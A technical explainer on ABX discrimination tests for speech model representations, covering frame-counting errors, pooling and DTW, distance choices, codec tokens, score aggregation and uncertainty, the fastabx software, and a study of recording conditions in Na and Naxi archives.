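Suppose someone says "beg" from 125 to 365 milliseconds into a recording, with the vowel from 195 to 295. If frames are 20 ms apart, the word's first frame is 125/20 − 0.5 = 5.75, rounded up to 6, and its last is 365/20 − 0.5 = 17.75, rounded down to 17, which makes 12 frames. If frames are 80 ms apart, the first is 1.06, rounded up to 2, and the last is 4.06, rounded down to 4, which makes three. The table also gives the counts for two of the word's phones.

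| Snippet | 20 ms steps, correct | 20 ms steps, last frame missing | 80 ms steps, correct | 80 ms steps, last frame missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beg" (240 ms) | 12 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| its vowel (100 ms) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| its final "g" (70 ms) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The error removes a twelfth of the word at a step of 20 ms and a third of it, including the whole "g", at 80 ms. Poli and colleagues accordingly found the error most serious at steps of 40 to 80 ms.

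The effect on the score depends on what the missing frame contained. Here it covers 320 to 400 ms, which is most of the "g" and the start of the next sound. Losing it does little harm when B is "bag", because the vowels that distinguish the words are still there. If B were "bet", most of the evidence for telling the words apart would be gone.

The audio generation papers *AudioLM* (2022) and *Moshi* (2024) calculated their ABX error rates with the default settings of the Libri-Light code, so the mistake probably affects their figures. Comparing the number of frames in each snippet with the snippet's duration divided by the step would reveal the mistake.

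### Pooling or aligning the frames

Two recordings of "beg" rarely have the same number of frames. Pooling solves this by reducing each sequence to one vector containing the mean or maximum of each component across frames. It is quick, but it discards the order of the frames.

Suppose a representation has one component, which tracks the pitch of the voice. X is a rise over three frames (1, 2, 4), A is the same rise spoken more slowly (1, 1, 3, 4), and B is a fall (4, 2, 1). The mean is 2.33 for both X and B but 2.25 for A, so mean pooling puts X closer to B and gets the triplet wrong. All three maxima are 4, so maximum pooling gives a tie.

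Dynamic time warping (DTW) keeps the order. It looks for the cheapest way to match the frames of two sequences from start to end, where one frame may match several frames of the other sequence. The calculation fills in a table with one row for each frame of X and one column for each frame of A. The number in a cell is the lowest total cost of matching the frames of X down to that row with the frames of A up to that column. It equals the distance between the cell's own two frames plus the smallest of the totals in three neighbouring cells: the one above, the one to the left, and the one diagonally above and to the left.

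The first cell holds only the distance between the two first frames, and cells along the top and left edges have only one neighbour to build on. With the absolute difference as the distance between frames, the table of costs for X and A is:

| | A₁ = 1 | A₂ = 1 | A₃ = 3 | A₄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| X₂ = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X₃ = 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In the cell for X₂ and A₃, the two frames differ by 1 and the smallest total in the three neighbouring cells (2 above, 1 to the left, 0 diagonally) is 0, so the cell's total is 1. The bottom right cell gives the total distance for the whole alignment, which is also 1. The same calculation for X and B gives 6, so X is closer to A and the triplet is correct.

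Sun and colleagues divide the total by the number of matched pairs on the path, which here gives 1/4 for A and 6/3 = 2 for B. Without this step, long snippets look more distant because their totals include more terms. Suppose X and B both have 12 frames and A has 30. If the average cost per pair is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, the totals are at least 3.0 for A and about 2.4 for B, so B has the lower total even though A matches X better on average.

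DTW can stretch any frame without penalty, so it barely registers differences in duration. This is a problem in Japanese, for example, where a longer vowel can make a different word. The sequences 1, 1, 4 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 have a DTW distance of zero, but mean pooling separates them, with means of 2 and 1.6. DTW also makes little sense when X and A contain different words, as in many speaker and room tests, because it then matches unrelated sounds. The mean is the more natural choice for such tests.

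Maximum pooling keeps brief events that an average would hide, such as the burst of a "t". However, a single click in the recording can determine the result, and longer snippets tend to have higher maxima.

Choi and colleagues compared the mean with the middle frame of each word. The middle frame preserved more information about which word it was, while the mean preserved more of the similarity between synonyms. *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* describes a third approach, in which a neural network learns to compress a snippet of any length into a single vector of 130 numbers. This makes alignment unnecessary, but according to the paper, turning a changing sound into one fixed vector loses information.

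The pooling method may also affect which layer looks best. SpidR 2.0 did best at layer 10 in the triphone test, which used DTW, and at layer 7 in a word retrieval test, which used mean pooling. The two tests also differ in task and unit size, so pooling may not explain the difference.

### Which distance

Cosine distance is the usual choice. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y, or 1 − x·y / (|x||y|), so it depends only on their directions. Choi and colleagues chose it because cosine is part of the training objective of every model they tested. Angular distance uses the angle itself, and Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths.

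When each snippet has a single pooled vector, cosine and angular distance always give the same ABX decision, because the cosine decreases as the angle grows. Euclidean distance also gives the same decision if all vectors are first scaled to the same length.

With DTW, the choice between angle and cosine distance can change which snippet is closer, because costs add up over frames and cosine distance gives large angles disproportionate weight. Say A differs from X by 20 degrees in one frame and by 0 degrees in another, while B differs by 12 degrees in both. The angles add up to 20 degrees for A and 24 for B, so A is closer. The cosine distances add up to 0.060 for A and 0.044 for B, so B is closer.

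A more serious problem arises when one component is much larger than the rest. Let the first two components encode the vowel, with "beg" at (3, 1) and "bag" at (2, 2), and add a third component that has nothing to do with the vowel:

| Third component of A, B, X | Cosine distance X to A | Cosine distance X to B | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.11 | correct |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0.0001 | correct |
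| 100, 50, 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | wrong |

In the second row, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is at least 0.9999, but the triplet still comes out correct. In the third row, the large component varies between recordings, and this outweighs the difference between the vowels. Euclidean distance also fails on this row, and by a wider margin, since X is 50 from A and 1.4 from B.

Real models can have a few components with much larger averages than the rest. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues averaged each of the 1,024 components of XLSR-53 over Spanish recordings. At layer 10, the largest average was 86, the second largest was 15, and the median was 0.9. At layers 22 and 23, the largest exceeded 27,000 and the second largest was about 8,000. Cosine similarities between randomly chosen frames were almost never negative and came close to 1 in the last layers.

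They then tested whether this does any harm. For each of 30 Spanish words, they took ten recordings of sentences containing it and used each occurrence as a query to search a pool of 1,000 sentences by DTW with cosine distance. With XLSR-53, 55% of the ten best matches contained the word, compared with 17% for classical features. One of the ten matches was usually the query's own recording, which inflates both figures equally. The search worked even in the last layers, where the similarities were almost uniform.

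*[b] = [d]* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for wav2vec 2.0. The paper tests whether differences between speech sounds behave like arithmetic, so that the vector for "d" minus "t" plus "p" lands near "b". In the later layers, the arithmetic succeeded less often, which the paper attributes to all cosine similarities collapsing towards 1. WavLM showed no such collapse. The two findings are compatible, because similarities near 1 are harmful only if the large components vary a lot. They also come from different models and tasks.

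To find out which case applies to a particular model, the experimenter can subtract each component's mean over the corpus, divide by its standard deviation, and run the test again. If the score changes a lot, a few large components were dominating the distances. Standardising isn't always an improvement, because it also amplifies components that contain only noise, so both scores are worth reporting.

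### Speech tokens and long frames

Some systems replace each frame's vector with a speech token, a code from a finite list called a codebook. *GSLM2* uses one of the two common ways to compute a distance between tokens. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the code and 0 everywhere else. The cosine distance is then 0 for identical codes and 1 for different ones. This suits a study of language models trained on tokens, since these models receive only the identity of each code.

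*AudioLM* represents each code by the vector it stands for, so two codes with similar vectors count as close. This generally makes finer distinctions than one-hot vectors do. With one-hot vectors and only three tokens per snippet, the distances can take just a few values, and ties are common.

Many audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound into tokens, produce several tokens per frame. The first codebook gives a rough approximation of the frame's vector, and each further codebook encodes what the previous ones left out. The ABX score can therefore depend on how many codebooks are used to compute the distance. In *Codec Does Matter* (2024), X-Codec's ABX error rate fell steadily as the number of codebooks rose from one to eight.

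Mimi, the codec with 80 ms frames, has eight codebooks. *Moshi*, the paper that introduced it, reports a within-speaker triphone test on the first codebook alone, which the developers had trained to imitate WavLM. The error rate was 8.1% for one version and 8.7% for another, compared with 23.3% without training to imitate WavLM. SpeechTokenizer, a codec with 20 ms frames, had an error rate of 3.3%.

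In *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet argue that no ABX test of Mimi can separate the phone under test from its neighbours, because a single token often covers parts of several phones. In the sentences they examined, phones lasted 82 and 74 ms on average, with a standard deviation of more than 45 ms.

As an alternative, Saloev and colleagues counted how often tokens and phones occur together. They used the two sentences that all 630 speakers of the TIMIT corpus read. For each sentence, they kept only the speakers whose recordings had the most common number of frames, which left 58 speakers for one sentence and 55 for the other. They labelled each token with the phone that filled most of its 80 ms, then calculated entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the phone given the token was only about 0.3 bits, and on average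 the most likely phone accounted for 89% of a token's occurrences. The entropy of the token given the phone was 2.6 bits, equivalent to about six equally likely tokens per phone.

They summarised the relationship with phone-normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about phones that the tokens remove. It was 0.84 for the first codebook in both sentences, and between 0.56 and 0.67 for the others. When they shuffled the tokens, the first codebook scored 0.22 and 0.29. These random baselines are high because there was little data, with 42 tokens from each of 58 speakers for one sentence and 35 from each of 55 for the other.

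The study has the same problem it identifies in ABX. Its method relies on the influence of neighbouring phones averaging out over many contexts, but two sentences provide very few. If every speaker says the same words, a token that encodes a whole stretch of "greasy" will look like a reliable sign of whichever phone fills most of its frame.

Saloev and colleagues found that the tokens for 14 of the 15 phones that occur in both sentences differed significantly between the sentences. The average difference was 0.61 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69, compared with 0.14 for randomly mixed data. They conclude that the first codebook encodes phones as they sound in a particular context.

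How much of the objection remains if the neighbouring sounds are the same in A, B and X? In the earlier example of "beg", the three 80 ms frames contain the following, in milliseconds:

| Frame | "b" | vowel | "g" | next sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160–240 ms | 35 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 240–320 ms | 0 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| 320–400 ms | 0 | 0 | 45 | 35 |

If B is "bag" with the same timing, its frames contain the same amounts of "b" and "g", so these consonants can't make B look closer than A. They do dilute the vowel, but if each frame's vector were simply the average of the sounds it covers, the total difference would stay the same. If the two vowels are 4 apart, the three frames differ by 2.25, 2.75 and 0, an average of 1.67. With 20 ms frames, the difference is larger within the vowel and zero elsewhere, and the average over the 12 frames is again 1.67. Real codecs don't average this neatly,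 but the example shows that long frames don't necessarily hide the contrast.

The position of the word relative to the frames causes more trouble. If the speaker had started 40 ms later, the three frames would contain 5, 80 and 15 ms of the vowel instead of 45, 55 and 0. Two identical pronunciations can therefore produce different tokens because they start at different points in a frame. This affects A and B alike, so it adds noise and pushes the error rate towards 50%. Frames at the edges of the snippet can also include neighbouring sounds, such as the 35 ms of the next sound in the last frame.

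So Mimi's 8.1% error rate probably overstates how badly its tokens separate phones, and part of the gap to SpeechTokenizer's 3.3% comes from the difference in frame length. The missing last frame in the Libri-Light code adds to the uncertainty. One could reduce the noise from the frame positions by adding 0, 20, 40 or 60 ms of silence before each recording and averaging the four error rates.

The objection holds fully for tests of single phones that don't control for neighbouring phones, since the neighbours may bias the result towards A or B. It also holds for any claim that a particular token represents a particular phone, because a triphone test shows only that the tokens for "beg" and "bag" differ, not which of the three tokens accounts for the difference.

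The previous section's comparison, which puts the neighbouring sounds first in BY and then in ACROSS, could also measure the context dependence that Saloev and colleagues describe. If Mimi's tokens depend on context as strongly as they appear to in the two TIMIT sentences, the error rate should rise much more from BY to ACROSS for Mimi than for a model with 20 ms frames.

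## Computing the score and its uncertainty

Once a model has produced the distances, the score for one cell is an average over its triplets. Let n_A, n_B and n_X be the numbers of recordings that can serve as A, B and X. Then:

score = Σ c(a, b, x) / (n_A × n_B × n_X)

The sum runs over every triplet in the cell, and c depends on the two distances:

- c = 1 if d(x, a) < d(x, b)
- c = ½ if d(x, a) = d(x, b)
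- c = 0 if d(x, a) > d(x, b)

If the test has no ACROSS property, A and X come from the same set of recordings. The sum then omits triplets in which A and X are the same recording, and the divisor becomes n_A × (n_A − 1) × n_B.

The half point for ties matters most for speech tokens, because they allow only a few different distances. A model that gives every snippet the same vector produces only ties, and with the half point it correctly scores 50%. Otherwise, it would score 0% or 100%, depending on whether the programmer wrote "less than" or "less than or equal to".

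Suppose a representation reduces each snippet to a single number. The A snippets are speaker 1's two takes of "beg", at 1 and 4. The B snippets are speaker 1's two takes of "bag", at 6 and 10. The X snippets are speaker 2's two takes of "beg", at 2 and 5.

| X | A | B | X to A | X to B | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
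| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The values of c add up to 6.5, so the ABX score is 6.5/8, or 81%, and the ABX error rate is 19%.

### From many cells to one number

A phone test on a real corpus has thousands of cells of very different sizes, and there are several ways to average them. Here are four cells from an imaginary test:

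| Phone pair | Speaker | Neighbouring sounds | Triplets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vowels of "beg" and "bag" | 1 | "b" and "g" | 900 | 90% |
| vowels of "beg" and "bag" | 1 | "s" and "t" | 100 | 70% |
| vowels of "beg" and "bag" | 2 | "b" and "g" | 100 | 50% |
| "r" and "l" | 1 | "a" and "a" | 100 | 60% |

Pooling all 1,200 triplets, which weights each cell by its size, gives 82.5%. The plain mean of the four cells is 67.5%. The usual method averages in steps. Averaging over neighbouring sounds gives 80% for speaker 1 and 50% for speaker 2 on the vowels. Averaging over speakers then gives 65% for the vowels, and averaging this with the other phone pair's 60% gives 62.5%. A second model that scored 80% in every cell would score lower than this one on pooled triplets (80% against 82.5%) but much higher on the stepwise average (80% against 62.5%).

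Pooling gives common sounds far more weight than their frequency justifies. A within-speaker cell has 900 triplets with ten takes of each word and 7,600 with twenty, so a sound that occurs twice as often gets more than eight times the weight. Stepwise averaging removes this effect, but the result is noisier because a cell with a handful of triplets counts as much as one with thousands.

The Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a series of competitions for systems that learn speech sounds without transcripts, used stepwise averaging in 2017. Millet and Dunbar selected 5,202 of its triplets by hand so that neighbouring sounds, speakers and phones were almost exactly balanced, which let them use the plain average. They also tried weighting each triplet by the share of listeners who got it right, so that a model loses more for missing an easy contrast. The weighting reversed the order of two models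 on French. Without it, a recogniser trained on transcripts scored 92.8% and a network pre-trained on transcripts of ten languages scored 92.3%. With it, the recogniser scored 93.4% and the network 94.0%.

An average can hide effects that cancel out. When Schatz and colleagues looked at consonants and vowels separately, the RASTA filter lowered the error rate for consonants by 3.4 to 3.7 points but raised it for vowels by 1.8 points across talkers and 4.5 points across contexts.

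Zhong and colleagues make their accent test more sensitive by selecting words that distinguish two accents especially well, instead of averaging over all valid triplets. The resulting score applies only to those words. If the selection uses the same vectors as the final score, it also inflates the score, for the same reason that picking the best layer does.

### What 60% or 80% means

A simple model helps with reading these percentages. Suppose each snippet is a single number, with A and X drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and B from one with mean m and the same standard deviation. We can then calculate how often X is closer to A than to B for a given m.

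The triplet is correct if (x − a)² < (x − b)². Moving everything to one side and factorising gives:

(b − a)(2x − a − b) < 0

So the two factors must have opposite signs. Both are sums of normal variables and therefore normal. The first, b − a, has mean m and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The second, 2x − a − b, has mean −m and variance 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. They are jointly normal and their covariance is Var(a) − Var(b) = 0, so they are independent and the probabilities of their signs multiply.

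Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first factor is positive with probability Φ(m/√2), and the second is negative with probability Φ(m/√6). Adding the case where both signs are reversed gives:

P(correct) = Φ(m/√2) Φ(m/√6) + Φ(−m/√2) Φ(−m/√6)

A triplet is correct if A and B are in the expected order and X is on the side of their midpoint where A is expected, or if neither is true. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier with access to both distributions and a boundary halfway between their means.

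| Distance between means (m) | ABX score | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 69% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 88% | 93% |
| 4 | 95% | 98% |

An ABX score of 60% corresponds to category means about 1.1 standard deviations apart, where the classifier would be right 71% of the time. A score of 80% corresponds to 2.35 standard deviations and a classifier accuracy of 88%. ABX scores are lower because the test uses one noisy example of each category, while the classifier uses the true means. A score of 60% can therefore reflect a real difference that most individual recordings show only weakly, and categories that score 80% still overlap noticeably.

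Psychophysicists call m the sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). *R/dprime.ABX.R*, part of a package for the statistics language R, solves the same formula for d′, given a percentage of correct answers. The package also offers a second formula, which Knoblauch, in *d' for ABX Paradigm*, describes as based on independent observations of each stimulus. It replaces Φ(m/√6) with Φ(m/2), the probability that X falls on the correct side of a fixed boundary, and gives 79% correct answers instead of 75% at m = 2. The first formula is the right one here because a model that only compares distances has no fixed boundary.

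That formula never gives less than 50%, and the R function stops with an error if the score it is given is lower. A score well below chance therefore means that the recordings break an assumption of the model, for example because B and X were recorded in the same room more often than A and X were.

Unequal variability can also cause it. Suppose Tom's and Mia's recordings have the same mean, but standard deviations of 3 and 1. When Tom is the speaker of A and X, B tends to lie in the middle of his recordings, and the score is 38%. When Mia is the speaker of A and X, the score is 74%. Experimenters should therefore test each pair of categories in both directions and average the results, which gives 56% here.

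Real vectors have hundreds of components, and most of them vary for reasons unrelated to the tested property. If the category means are 4 standard deviations apart in one direction, and the vectors have 100 components that all vary with a standard deviation of 1, the ABX score with Euclidean distance drops from 95% for that direction alone to about 67% for the full vectors. A classifier that used only the right direction would still be 98% accurate. A low score can therefore result from either a small difference between categories or unrelated variation that hides a large one.

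### Why thousands of triplets can come from three speakers

The eight triplets in the first example used six recordings. If speaker 2's second "beg" had been at 3 instead of 5, all eight triplets would have been correct, and the score would have been 100% instead of 81%. Triplets that share a recording tend to be correct or incorrect together, and so do triplets that share a speaker.

Suppose a phone test has 10,000 triplets from three speakers, who score 60%, 70% and 80%. The formula for independent answers gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or 0.46 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from 69.1% to 70.9%. This interval doesn't account for the differences between speakers, and a fourth speaker could easily score 55% or 85%.

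The bootstrap gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. It draws speakers at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample has as many speakers as the original, so some speakers appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these scores. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, resamples speakers because frames from the same speaker are correlated, and uses 1,000 draws. Schatz and colleagues resampled their 20 speakers in 2013.

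With three speakers there are 27 equally likely draws. The draw that takes the 60% speaker three times has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The same is true of the 80% speaker, so the interval runs from 60% to 80%, the whole range of the data. This is still too narrow, because three speakers are too few to estimate well how much speakers vary. A t-interval allows for this and runs from 45% to 95%, which includes chance.

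According to *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022), if one could collect 100 datasets and compute such an interval from each, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. The paper resamples whole blocks of related utterances and computes the difference between two recognisers on each draw. The same approach suits comparisons of two speech models. If a second model scores 62%, 72% and 82% on the three speakers, the two models' intervals overlap almost completely, yet the second model is 2 points better in every draw. This is how Schatz and colleagues could find small but significant differences between neighbouring numbers of frequency channels.

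An interval for the difference also helps distinguish a negligible effect from insufficient data. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* counts an effect as present if the interval excludes zero and as negligible if both ends of the interval are close to zero. A wide interval that includes zero is inconclusive.

The score can vary with the choice of word pairs as well as the choice of speakers. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) faced a similar problem with human listeners, each of whom heard several clips, and drew listeners and clips independently in each bootstrap round. It concluded that listeners did better than chance only if the lower bound of the interval was above 50%. A phone test can draw speakers and word pairs in the same way. If a speaker is drawn twice and a word pair three times, a triplet with that speaker and word pair counts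 six times.

Resampling can draw the same speaker or recording more than once. In a speaker test, a speaker drawn twice is paired with themselves, and the program has to skip that pair because it can't produce a valid triplet. When there are too few speakers and the experimenter resamples recordings instead, a recording drawn twice can end up as both A and X, at a distance of zero. With ten recordings per category, this affects one in ten combinations of A and X, enough to raise a chance-level score from 50% to 55%, so the program should treat the copies as one recording. An interval computed by resampling recordings applies only to the speakers in the corpus, since it leaves out the variation between people.

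Mixed-effects regression is the main alternative to resampling. It estimates the effect of interest along with a random shift for each group of related results, such as those from one speaker or one test corpus. *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* fits such regressions to the ABX error rates of small networks trained on English and Mandarin, then tests the differences with analysis of variance. The task was to distinguish two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't have. The error rate was 1.6 points lower with 10% Mandarin in the training data than with English alone, 2.2 points lower with 25%, and 3.5 points lower with 50%. Only the differences for 25% and 50% were significant.

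The error bars in that study cover two training samples and two test samples. Measuring the effect of the training data or the random starting point requires training the network again, because every resampling of the test speakers uses the same trained network.

### What to compare the score with

Chance level is 50%, but a finite set of recordings will rarely give exactly 50% even if the model ignores the tested property. A permutation test measures how much the score varies by chance. The experimenter shuffles the ON labels among recordings with the same BY values, recomputes the score, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as high as the real labels do. The mean score over all possible shuffles is exactly 50%, because every labelling that makes one recording A and another B has an equally likely counterpart that swaps them.

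If a label applies to a whole group of recordings, the shuffling must keep that group together. In an accent test, for example, each speaker has one accent, so the experimenter must shuffle accents among speakers, not recordings. With four speakers for each of two accents, there are only 35 ways to split the eight speakers into two equal groups, so the p-value can't fall below 1/35, or 2.9%. With two speakers per accent, there are only three ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1/3 and no result can be significant.

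The earlier check, with all three snippets from the same category, always gives 50% if the program includes every pair of A and B in both orders, because swapping A and B turns each correct triplet into an error. Splitting one category by something that shouldn't matter is more informative. For example, A and X could be Mia's recordings from Monday and B her recordings from Tuesday. A score of 65% would mean that the session alone changes the vectors, which would make a speaker score of 70% on the same corpus much less impressive.

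It is often most useful to compare a network's score with that of simple acoustic features on the same triplets. On their hand-picked English triplets, Millet and Dunbar got 78.2% for mel-frequency features. A network that scored 80% on that task would have gained very little from its training, even if its score was far above chance. The baseline also depends on the triplets. The same features scored 73.4% on the original English test set, which has labelling errors and imprecise boundaries. The network pre-trained on ten languages scored 92.1% on the original set and 92.0% on the hand-picked triplets, so its lead over the acoustic features fell from 18.7 to 13.8 points.

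Even simpler features can expose flaws in the choice of triplets. If a snippet's duration or average loudness alone scores 65% in a speaker test, the recordings differ in more than the voice. Comparisons with listeners take more work, but they show how hard a contrast is. In Sun and colleagues' tests of English stress, listeners and models struggled with the same word pairs, so a high error rate on those pairs needn't mean that a model is poor.

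### Software

Three programs account for most published scores. The oldest, ABXpy (v0.1, March 2015), accepts any combination of ON, BY and ACROSS. The Libri-Light evaluation code covers the standard phone tests. fastabx (Poli et al., 2025) is as flexible as ABXpy. It also keeps the last frame, which the Libri-Light code drops, so scores from these two programs aren't directly comparable.

Version 0.9.0 of fastabx came out on 13 September 2026, according to its PyPI page, *Fast ABX evaluation*. It needs Python 3.12 or later and PyTorch 2.10 or later. It saves time by computing distances in batches, on either a CPU or a GPU. *MauBERT* computed all its scores on a CPU. *GSLM2* used fastabx for both continuous vectors and speech tokens.

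The user supplies vectors and a table of labels, then names the property for each role. This sketch specifies a phone test across speakers and a speaker test across rooms:

```
phones = Task(data, on="#phone",
              by=["prev-phone", "next-phone"], across=["speaker"])
voices = Task(data, on="speaker",
              by=["syllable"], across=["room"])
```

A second command computes the distances and the score of each cell, and a third averages the cells in the order the user chooses, such as neighbouring sounds first and then speakers. The user has to supply the room column, because the label files for the standard phone tests don't include one.

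Large cells take a long time to compute, so fastabx can limit the number of recordings per role. With 100 recordings each for A, B and X, a cell has a million triplets and requires 20,000 distances, one from each X to every A and every B. With a limit of ten, it has 1,000 triplets and requires 200 distances. The example on PyPI uses a limit of ten and gives an error rate of 3.378% for HuBERT. The last digits depend on which recordings the program drew, so it is worth repeating the run with other random draws before comparing two models that are a few tenths of a point apart.

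PyPI also has a small example that can be used to check a new installation. It draws 50 vectors from each of two eight-component normal distributions, whose means differ by 2 in every component, and gives an error rate of 3.06%. The means are √(8 × 2²), or about 5.7, standard deviations apart. The one-component formula would give an error rate of 1.0% at that distance, and accounting for the random variation in all eight components raises it to about 3%.

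## Testing whole recordings for room, microphone and speech content

An ABX test of recording conditions needs recordings with documented conditions. Linguists who document endangered languages often keep notes on these conditions, and Fily and colleagues used such notes to test what XLSR-53 encodes about a recording as a whole. Their audio comes from Pangloss, an open archive of little-documented languages, and is in Na, which has about 50,000 native speakers, and Naxi, which has about 200,000. XLSR-53 was trained on 56,000 hours of audio in 53 other languages.

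They cut each recording into snippets of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds and took the vectors from layer 21 of the model's 24 layers. They used maximum pooling to reduce each snippet to one vector of 1,024 components, and compared these vectors by cosine distance. A and X are two snippets from one recording, and B is a snippet from another. This gives one ABX score for each pair of recordings.

The ON property is therefore the recording and everything specific to it, including the room, microphone, day and words. A score well above 50% means only that the vectors reflect some difference between the two recordings. To work out which difference, Fily and colleagues compared the scores with the archive's metadata. When all three snippets came from the same recording, the scores were close to 50%, as expected.

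They chose layer 21 after trials on a validation set, and because earlier studies had found that linguistic information declines in the last three layers. In a French companion paper, *Mesure du niveau de proximité entre enregistrements audio*, Fily, Wisniewski and colleagues (2024) report that the choice of layer strongly affected the results of a probe for linguistic information but not their ABX scores.

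### Seven tellings of one folk tale

The largest of their three experiments uses a Na folk tale that the same woman told seven times between 2006 and 2018. She told it either to the linguist, who spoke little Na, or to a native speaker.

| Telling | Year | Length | Microphone | Room | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2006 | 518 s | table | not damped | linguist |
| 2 | 2007 | 440 s | table | damped | linguist |
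| 3 | 2008 | 707 s | table | damped | linguist |
| 4 | 2014 | 527 s | headset | damped | native speaker |
| 5 | 2014 | 423 s | headset | damped | native speaker |
| 6 | 2018 | 348 s | headset and table | not damped | linguist |
| 7 | 2018 | 635 s | headset and table | not damped | linguist |

With 10-second snippets, the ABX score was 79% for telling 1 against telling 2 and 81% for telling 1 against telling 3. Fily and colleagues attribute the difference between telling 1 and the other two to the room, because telling 1 comes from a room with audible reverberation and the others from a damped room.

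The metadata for tellings 2 and 3 differ only in year and length, yet the two recordings scored 67% against each other, according to the French paper. Something the metadata don't list must separate them, such as the position of the microphone, the recording level or the woman's voice a year later. In the one-number model from the previous section, 67% corresponds to recordings about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and 80% to 2.35. So much of the difference between telling 1 and the others could exist without any change of room.

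The problem is worse because no year has recordings from both kinds of room. Anything that changed between field trips, such as the recorder, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the room.

Fily and colleagues therefore used an audio editor to add artificial reverberation to telling 2 at settings of 5, 10, 15 and 20%. They compared each version with telling 1 using 5-second snippets. The score fell at 5%, the closest match, and then rose. If the vectors had reflected only the processing, the score would have risen from the start.

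A small example shows what we can and can't conclude from this result. Suppose the first component of a vector tracks reverberation and the second tracks everything else that changed between 2006 and 2007. Telling 2 is at (0, 0) and telling 1 is at (5, 3). Each percentage point of reverberation added to telling 2 moves it by 1 along the first component.

| Added reverberation | Position of telling 2 | Distance to telling 1 |
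|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0, 0) | 5.8 |
| 5% | (5, 0) | 3.0 |
| 10% | (10, 0) | 5.8 |
| 15% | (15, 0) | 10.4 |
| 20% | (20, 0) | 15.3 |

The distance falls and rises as in the experiment, but it never reaches zero, because reverberation can't remove the difference in the second component. The experiment is good evidence that XLSR-53's vectors depend on reverberation and that reverberation causes part of the difference between tellings 1 and 2. Comparing the lowest score with the score for tellings 2 and 3 at the same snippet length would show how large that part is. If the two scores were equal, reverberation would account for everything beyond the ordinary difference between sessions.

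### Two microphones on the same performance

Tellings 6 and 7 were each recorded simultaneously with a headset microphone and a handheld microphone on a small table stand. Comparing the headset and table recordings of telling 6 gave one of the highest scores in the experiment. Comparing two different tellings recorded with the same microphone gave a score only slightly above the level for snippets from a single recording. So for 10-second snippets, switching microphones changed the vectors more than switching tellings did.

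The comparison between headset and table microphones is the cleanest in the study because the speaker, words, room and day are the same. However, the headset microphone is closer to the mouth, so the table recording contains more room echo relative to the voice. The undamped room increases this difference. The score therefore measures the microphone together with its position, and some of the effect may again be reverberation.

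Fily and colleagues argue that the scores in this experiment come from the acoustic setup rather than the words. The tellings that share a microphone also support this. Telling 7 is 1.8 times as long as telling 6, so the woman must have told the story differently or much more slowly, yet the two were hard to tell apart on either microphone.

### The pair that scored 54%

Tellings 4 and 5 scored only 54% against each other. The English paper says all other pairs scored at least 71%, which can't be right if tellings 2 and 3 scored 67%. The French version limits the claim to pairs that include telling 4 or 5.

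Fily and colleagues suggest that the woman adapted her speech to the native listener, but the two tellings also share the year, the microphone and the room. Tellings 6 and 7 share the year, the room and, when compared on the same microphone, the equipment. Their scores were also close to chance, although the listener was the linguist, so this kind of overlap is enough to bring scores close to chance.

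The high scores of tellings 4 and 5 against the others don't isolate the effect of the listener either, because every other telling differs from them in year, and also in microphone, room or both. The archive has no comparison in which only the listener changes.

### Better triplets from the same archive

Since A and X always come from the same recording, they share everything about that session. The design can't separate a lasting property, such as the room, from an accident of the day. Some of the existing recordings allow stricter triplets in which A and X come from different tellings:

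| Test | X | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | telling 2 (2007, damped) | telling 3 (2008, damped) | telling 1 (2006, not damped) |
| Microphone | telling 6, headset | telling 7, headset | telling 7, table |

In the room test, A and B are each one year away from X, so time affects both distances about equally. In the microphone test, telling is an ACROSS property, so A and B contain the same performance and X contains a different one. If the headset recordings still matched, the score would reflect an effect of the microphone and its position that carries over between tellings. Each test involves only two or three sessions, too few for a reliable interval.

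### Songs and speech by one singer

The second experiment uses five recordings of a professional Naxi singer: two songs in a style called Guqi, one in the Wo Menda style, one spoken narrative, and a piece called Alili that is half spoken and half sung. With 10-second snippets, the vectors strongly distinguished the three songs from the narrative. The pair of Guqi songs had the lowest score, 57%, although their words differ. Fily and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain properties of the voice and that it may be possible to detect the style of a song.

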